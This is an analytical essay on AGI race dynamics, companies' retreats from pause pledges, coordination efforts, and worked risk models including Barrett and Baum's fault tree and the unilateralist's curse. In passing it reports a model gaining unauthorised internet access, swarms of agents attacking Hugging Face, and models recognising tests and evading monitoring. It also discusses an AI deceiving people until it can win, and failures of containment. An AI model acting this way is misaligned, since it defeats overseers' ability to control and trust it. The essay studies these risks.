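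This is almost exactly how team A reasons, but Anthropic also had reasons other than rivalry. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It added that the American government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that full protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic would have faced the ambiguous tests and the hackers even if every rival had been careful.

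Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on published goals and regular risk reports. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued that making them so specific had been a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, so a company that drops the promise for that reason makes its other promises less believable.

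Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind said in its framework of the same year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

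Clauses like these could spread one project's carelessness through the industry. If a careless developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI might relax its safeguards in response, and Google DeepMind could then cite both developers to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing what competitors might do. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

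The companies' explanations are weak evidence about their motives, because a company that wants to sell its next model has a good reason to blame its rivals. The explanations also don't show that the pressure came from projects with bad aims. The four companies that retreated have the highest overall grades in the institute's index, and they are one another's main competitors.

In the model, a reckless team may add no risk if a careful rival is more capable. If a team C joins the earlier example, with a capability of 0.8 and the same wish to avoid a disaster as A, it becomes A's closest rival. The risk is then 80% whether or not reckless B, with a capability of 0.6, is in the race. Likewise, if the leading companies are mostly racing one another, the careless minority may have had little to do with their weakened pledges.

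### "Worse developers will do it anyway"

Many people who want AGI to go well see competition from careless projects as a reason to hurry. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) writes that several very well-resourced actors whose goals are not aligned enough with humanity's wellbeing are already pursuing AGI, and will continue more or less unhindered. He concludes that developers with better intentions should "not hold back too much", so that their systems can at least counterbalance the others, but adds that they must weigh this against the case for caution.

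The argument for racing can be correct. When A faced a reckless B, racing reduced the chance of disaster from 100% to about 70%. But if A's capability had been only 0.5, it would have lost to B even without precautions, so hurrying would have been pointless. It could even have done harm if B had copied A's discoveries. Van Belle asks only for a counterbalance, so his argument requires good systems to be able to hold bad ones in check, even if the careful developer doesn't finish first. That is plausible if the threat is slow competition, but doubtful if it is an engineered disease.

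The argument is also awkward because nearly every developer can use it against some other developer. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Several of its staff later left, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had become a fierce critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Mistral warns about closed laboratories that decide in private what is safe, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns about authoritarian states.

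Some of these worries may well have been justified. But people who feared somebody else's AI kept founding companies to build their own, and each new company gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

A developer can also be wrong about a rival for years. Van Belle compares the argument to the reasoning of American scientists who worked on the atomic bomb because they knew Nazi Germany was pursuing one. Germany's project never came close to producing a bomb. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project, but almost all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

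Governments may accept even larger risks than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A race would also encourage secrecy and divert time and money from safety research. An official who accepted a 20% risk to avoid losing to a reckless rival would be making a terrible mistake if that rival was ten years behind.

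In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and use market pressure to spread them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

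In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies to Amodei that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic gets others to race as well. He thinks this isn't worth it because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei's evidence that good practices spread is mostly his own account of recruitment. It is hard to say whether the extra safety has been worth the extra speed, since nobody knows how quickly the others would have moved without Anthropic.

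Even where the argument works, it justifies only as much haste as it takes to beat the rival. A beats reckless B once A's safety is just under 0.3, and any further cut adds danger without any benefit. Developers who say they must keep going because of a worse rival should be able to name the rival, estimate how far behind it is, and slow down when their lead grows.

### Attempts to slow down together

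Real companies, unlike the teams in the model, can also make agreements. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing, but no company had volunteered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms.

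In July, employees of leading AI companies took up the cause in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI was speeding up the development of AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

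Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three steps without waiting for anyone else. It would give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The other two steps were common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

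Endorsing a slower pace is easy. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit, China and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI also complained that, without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down cannot know whether the others are doing the same. OpenAI's decision to pause anyway is decent evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible.

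The race continued despite the pauses. Mowshowitz recorded that by 19 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and that Anthropic was selling shares to the public that day.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work, and that it might extend the delay in January. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would lose less than six weeks of progress.

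Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical, since only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start training and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it had kept releasing its existing products. The post accepts that there was some kind of delay, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The delay does seem to have been real, but it was fairly small, and outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up.

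Amodei now wanted Congress to require such restraint. His proposals included independent audits, government power to block training or release, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model could help develop its successor. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raise them only as safeguards improve. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

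*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect big companies by imposing costs that small ones can't afford. Amodei's proposed rules were for frontier AI, so they need not burden a small firm that adapts an existing model, but a careless group doing the same thing would escape them too.

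Without a law, an agreement between companies would depend on their ability to see what the others were doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rivals find out. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by secretly breaking an agreement, and the more tempting it is to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have powerful unreleased models, which makes this a serious problem.

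Embedded evaluators could reduce the temptation to break agreements, because they would report violations. Companies that can make agreements need to know whether the others are keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't make agreements, so they can only use knowledge to judge how much safety they have to give up. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

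Even a perfect agreement among the leaders would not bind the projects that refused to join. Suppose careful teams A and C, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, stop competing with each other. A can then raise its safety from 0.2 to just under 0.3, which lowers the risk from 80% to about 70%. If A went further, reckless team B, with a capability of 0.6, would win. If B's capability were only 0.1, A could raise its safety to almost 0.8, and the risk would fall to about 20%. A reckless project that made no difference while the leaders raced each other can therefore limit how much they gain by cooperating.

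Much of the disagreement over what to do next is about how long the leading projects can wait. If the best Chinese models are still about seven months behind, a six-week delay uses up about a fifth of the American lead. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

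In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He wants American developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have the American developers resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

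## Calculating what the minority adds to total risk

A small minority of AGI projects could account for half the risk of catastrophe or for hardly any of it, depending on how the risks from separate projects combine. The worked example below illustrates this with invented inputs, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 20 projects are trying to build AGI and two of them lack human-friendly aims. If one of those two builds AGI and nobody stops it, the chance of a catastrophe (its harm rate) is 50%. For each of the other 18 projects, the harm rate is 5%.

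### Three rules for the same 20 projects

Under Rule 1, any project that builds AGI can cause a catastrophe, however late it is. Each project's risk is its reach probability, r, multiplied by its harm rate, h. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

risk = 1 − (1 − r<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − r<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − r<sub>20</sub>h<sub>20</sub>)

Each bracket is the chance that one project does not cause a catastrophe, so their product is the chance that none does.

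If every project has a 5% reach probability, each minority project carries a risk of 2.5% and each of the others 0.25%. The combined risk from the two minority projects is 1 − 0.975<sup>2</sup>, or 4.9%. The combined risk is 4.4% for the other 18 and 9.1% for all 20. The minority projects are therefore a tenth of the total but account for about half of the risk.

Under Rule 2, only the first AGI matters. Let w be the chance that a minority project builds it, for which the minority's capacity-weighted share is a reasonable stand-in. Once somebody has built AGI,

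risk = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 5%

If the minority has 2% of the resources, the total is 5.9%, of which the minority contributes 1 percentage point. It contributes more than half of the total only if w is above 9.1%. Removing the minority would lower the total by slightly less than 1 point, because another project would then come first, and its AGI would carry a 5% risk.

Rule 3 adds containment to Rule 1. If others stop 80% of minority systems before they cause a catastrophe, each minority project's risk falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, and the two projects together contribute 1.0%.

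| | Total risk | Risk without the minority | Points the minority adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: any AGI can cause a catastrophe | 9.1% | 4.4% | 4.7 |
| Rule 2: only the first AGI matters | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.9 |
| Rule 3: others contain 80% of minority systems | 5.4% | 4.4% | 1.0 |

The totals aren't quite comparable. Under Rule 2, somebody always builds AGI, while under the other rules there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 projects does. Applying the same 36% chance to Rule 2 would lower its total to 3.8%.

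Much of the gap between Rules 1 and 2 also comes from the inputs. Under Rule 1, every project had the same reach probability. If the two minority projects instead had a reach probability of 1% each, and each of the others had about 5.4%, the minority would have 2% of the combined reach probability, as it does under Rule 2. The total risk under Rule 1 would then be 5.7%, with about 1 point from the minority, almost the same as under Rule 2.

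The two rules give very different results for projects that are unlikely to build AGI first but likely to build it eventually. If the cost of building AGI keeps falling, each minority project might have a 50% chance of building it a few years after the first project does. Under Rule 1, the two minority projects would then carry a 44% risk together. Under Rule 2, they would still add only 1 percentage point, because that rule counts only the first project to build AGI.

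Rule 3 depends on containment working better against the minority than against everyone else. If others could also contain 80% of the well-meaning projects' dangerous systems, the total would fall to 1.9%, but the minority would again account for about half of it. One reason to expect containment to work better against the minority is that defenders would have better AI than a minority project that trails the leaders, though not better than one in the lead.

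### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Rule 1: total | Rule 1: minority adds | Rule 2: total | Rule 2: minority adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 4.7 | 5.9% | 0.9 |
| Minority's harm rate is 100% | 13.7% | 9.3 | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Minority's harm rate is 5%, like the others' | 4.9% | 0.5 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Others' harm rate is 1% | 5.8% | 4.9 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
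| Others' harm rate is 50%, like the minority's | 39.7% | 3.1 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Minority's chance of building AGI (or of being first) is a tenth as large | 4.9% | 0.5 | 5.1% | 0.1 |

Under Rule 2, the minority adds w times the difference between the two harm rates. If the rates are equal, the minority adds nothing, whatever its share. Under Rule 1, two projects with ordinary harm rates still add a little risk, as any two projects would.

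The table leaves out the minority's effect on everyone else. If the other projects cut corners for fear of losing to the minority, and their harm rate rose from 5% to 6%, the minority would add 1.9 points under Rule 2 instead of 0.9. With these inputs, that small increase in carelessness would add about as much risk as everything the minority might build.

Models that disagree can still be useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, recommends using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of the damage, but if the same measure reduces it most in both, that is enough for many decisions.

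The three rules can be compared using two possible measures. One might halve the minority's chance of building AGI, and the other might halve the harm rate of the well-meaning projects, from 5% to 2.5%. The figures show how many percentage points each measure would take off total risk.

| Measure | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the minority's chance of building AGI | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
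| Halve the others' harm rate | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Making the well-meaning projects safer does well under every rule, while holding back the minority does well only under Rule 1. This result depends on the well-meaning projects' starting harm rate. If that rate were 1%, the two measures would be about equally good under Rules 2 and 3, and holding back the minority would be far better under Rule 1.

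A harm rate of 50% also looks better informed than it is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, but an estimate of 1/3 based on the three known sides would hide that range.

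The same can be done for the minority. Perhaps the evidence is consistent with a harm rate from 5% to 100% and a chance of being first from 0.2% to 20%. Under Rule 2, the minority then adds between nothing and 19 points. This range is too wide to draw many conclusions from, but it shows the uncertainty that the single figure of 0.9 hides.

Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned people put it at 25%. He thinks some of this 250-fold gap may come from imprecise terms. A person who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, or almost no evidence on either. A policymaker would want to know which, because more research is likely to help the second person much more than the first.

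### Projects that share code, methods or suppliers

Rule 1 multiplies the projects' chances together as if they were independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk make this kind of assumption about their inputs, and that it is "rarely justified". Modellers make it anyway partly because working out how the inputs are related takes so much work. Ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related, and 20 projects have 190.

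AGI projects are related. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the projects in their 2020 survey shared staff or parent organisations, or collaborated with one another. Today's leading developers also use similar training methods and buy chips from a few suppliers.

When projects share methods, the calculated risk can be too high. In the example, each well-meaning project has a 5% harm rate, and Rule 1 treats their failures as unrelated. But perhaps all 18 use the same training method, and there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that makes any AGI trained with it catastrophic. If it has no such flaw, all of them are safe. Each project's harm rate is still 5%, but the chance of a catastrophe from the group falls from 4.4% to 3.0%, which is the 5% chance of a flaw multiplied by the 60% chance that at least one of them builds AGI.

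Shared code also changes which precautions work. Suppose that neither minority project can build AGI by itself, but there is a 5% chance that a leading project publishes the weights of one. Both minority projects would then use it, so each still has a 5% chance of reaching AGI. Their combined risk is 5% × (1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>), or about 3.8%. Shutting down one of them would lower this only to 2.5%, because the other would still get the weights. Persuading the leading project not to publish would remove the entire risk.

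Other connections make the calculated risk too low. Rule 3 multiplies a 50% harm rate by a 20% chance that containment fails, as if they were independent. But a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe is probably also harder to contain. If half of minority systems were too weak to do serious harm, and the other half would certainly cause a catastrophe unless stopped, the average harm rate would still be 50%. If defenders stopped all the weak systems and 60% of the strong ones, they would still contain 80% of all systems. But the average chance of a catastrophe from each minority AGI would be 20%, twice the 10% that Rule 3 gives.

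Defenders may share a weakness too. If every company protects itself with AI from the same developer, a trick that works on one company's system may work on all of them.

### Barrett and Baum's six conditions

The three rules treat a harm rate as a single number, but other models break it into parts. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers developed to show which combinations of failures could cause an accident, such as one at a nuclear power station. The top of the tree represents a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people in all respects. The catastrophe occurs only if all six conditions below it hold. The premises in the right-hand column come from the minority argument.

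| Condition | Related premise |
|---|---|
| An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent | 2: a minority project can build AGI |
| Somebody builds the AI that starts this process | 2, and the part of 4 about stopping the project |
| Containment fails | 4: nobody stops the system |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 1 and 3: the makers' aims are bad, and the system serves those aims or no human aim |
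| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 3: the system does not correct its makers |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 4: nobody stops the system |

A project that never tries to make its system's goals safe automatically meets the fourth condition. Barrett and Baum list "no attempt" as one kind of failure, alongside mistakes in theory, mistakes in implementation, and interference by an adversary, who may be a rogue member of the team. Their model therefore covers bad aims and honest mistakes under the same condition.

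The model fits some minority projects better than others. In it, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only after becoming powerful enough to dominate the world, so the model leaves out a cult that uses a weaker AI to design a disease. It is also of little use for assessing a general whose AGI obeys him perfectly, since it mainly covers AI that takes control from humanity.

Barrett and Baum put no numbers on the conditions. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did so a year later in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. They set the first, second and sixth to 1 for convenience and chose the others to represent the published arguments of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel.

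| Condition | Value for Bostrom's view | Value for Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Human attempts to make goals safe fail | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The first row reflects a disagreement about deception. Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would give itself away first, because lies are difficult to keep up. In the second row, Bostrom argues that human values are much harder to give to an AI than a simple goal such as counting grains of sand, while Goertzel expects AI to learn them with some difficulty, as it learns other complex things. In the third, Bostrom expects an AI to protect the goals it already has, while Goertzel suggests that very intelligent minds may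 converge on similar values.

Baum and colleagues combined the two views, giving more weight to whichever argument they found more plausible in each row, and got about 25%. They stress that they made the estimates with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method, and that the true figure could be lower by several orders of magnitude.

They gave Goertzel's view of deception a weight of 90%, partly because the AI of 2017 was far from able to outwit people with lies. That weight is harder to defend now that leading models sometimes recognise tests and evade monitoring. However, reversing the weights raises the total only from 25% to 29%, because the two values for containment were close together.

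The same numbers give a rough idea of how much bad aims could matter. If a hostile project makes no attempt at safe goals, the fourth probability becomes 1. This raises the chance of catastrophe from 51% to 57% with Bostrom's values, and from 10% to 25% with Goertzel's. Bad aims add much more risk if attempts at safe goals would usually succeed.

Few other researchers had built formal models of AGI risk by then. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases in August 2020 and found only 16 peer-reviewed articles that met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions, and five, including the two above, used some kind of modelling. Baum and colleagues left the case of several AGI systems to future research. They did note that some systems might be riskier than others and that people might need to avoid catastrophe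 from all of them, which is the situation Rule 1 describes.

These models are meant to help prevent an AGI catastrophe, but nobody can test any of them properly. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no past AGI catastrophes to compare these models with.

### The most optimistic of many well-meaning projects

A project in a group can act recklessly even if all the projects have human-friendly aims. Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, and each wants to publish only if doing so would be good for the world. The true value of publishing is −1, so they shouldn't, but none of them knows this. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3.

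The average estimate, −0.94, is almost exactly right. But the fifth laboratory publishes and the other four can't undo it, so the outcome depends entirely on the most overoptimistic laboratory.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Armstrong (2016) also begins with the winner's curse in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

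If each of N deciders has a chance p of wrongly thinking that a harmful act would be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' cases, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that at least one decider acts is about 50% with four deciders and 58% with five. It rises to 96% with 18 deciders, the number of well-meaning projects in the earlier example.

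A survey of aims would find no minority project among these laboratories, so removing every minority project would not solve the problem. The published weights could also help a project that does lack human-friendly aims.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories could share their evidence, though they might still disagree. Each could demand a higher estimate before acting, because a laboratory that is alone in favour is probably wrong. In a simple case where acts are as likely to be good as bad, two deciders should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1. The laboratories could also agree to follow a majority vote. With five deciders and p at 16%, the chance that at least three are wrong is only 3%, compared with a 58% chance that at least one is.

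Voting works so well here because the errors are independent. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so if one misjudges a danger, the others may too. Shared errors make a lone optimist less likely to act against everyone else's judgement, but they also make the majority more likely to be wrong.

A more general objection is that people who act alone have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some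 extra defiance helped.

Whether or not the reply works for whistleblowers, the objection is weaker for dangerous AGI. A country can recover from many bad leaks, and the next dissident may do better. But if one AGI release could kill millions of people, a good average record among people who act alone would provide little reassurance.

The curse can lead to a harmful release when each company is free to act alone, but a similar problem arises when all of them must agree, because one mistaken company can block a useful pause. If nine companies must all agree before any of them will pause, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a pause would do harm, there is a 61% chance that at least one will block it.

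None of the remedies would restrain a project with bad aims. Bostrom and colleagues address their advice to people who care about the common good. They consider a country that wants to vote on a risky scheme but will go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that the others might fairly exclude it from the vote. Excluding it would protect the vote but would not stop the country from going ahead.

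### Which rule to use

Rule 1 fits the view that one dangerous AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, however many good ones exist. An engineered disease is the clearest example of such a catastrophe. The rule also fits Yudkowsky's image of dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up, because new projects keep appearing. If two new minority projects like those in the example started every year for 20 years, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 64%.

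Rule 2 suits someone who expects the first AGI to determine the outcome. Barrett and Baum point out that an AI will prevent others from gaining power only if it is both able and motivated to do so, which means its makers have to design it that way. Otherwise, Rule 1 would apply.

Rule 3 suits someone who expects no single winner but thinks defenders can usually cope with a project that is behind. The evidence that they can is fairly good for slow economic competition and much weaker for disease. The right rule may depend on the kind of minority project. A company that grows by questionable means gives others time to respond, as in Rule 3, while a cult would look for an attack that fits Rule 1.

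Someone who is unsure which rule is right can average the results. With weights of 30% on Rule 1, 30% on Rule 2 and 40% on Rule 3, the minority in the example adds about 2 points to total risk. About two thirds of that comes from Rule 1, even though this person thinks Rule 1 is probably wrong.
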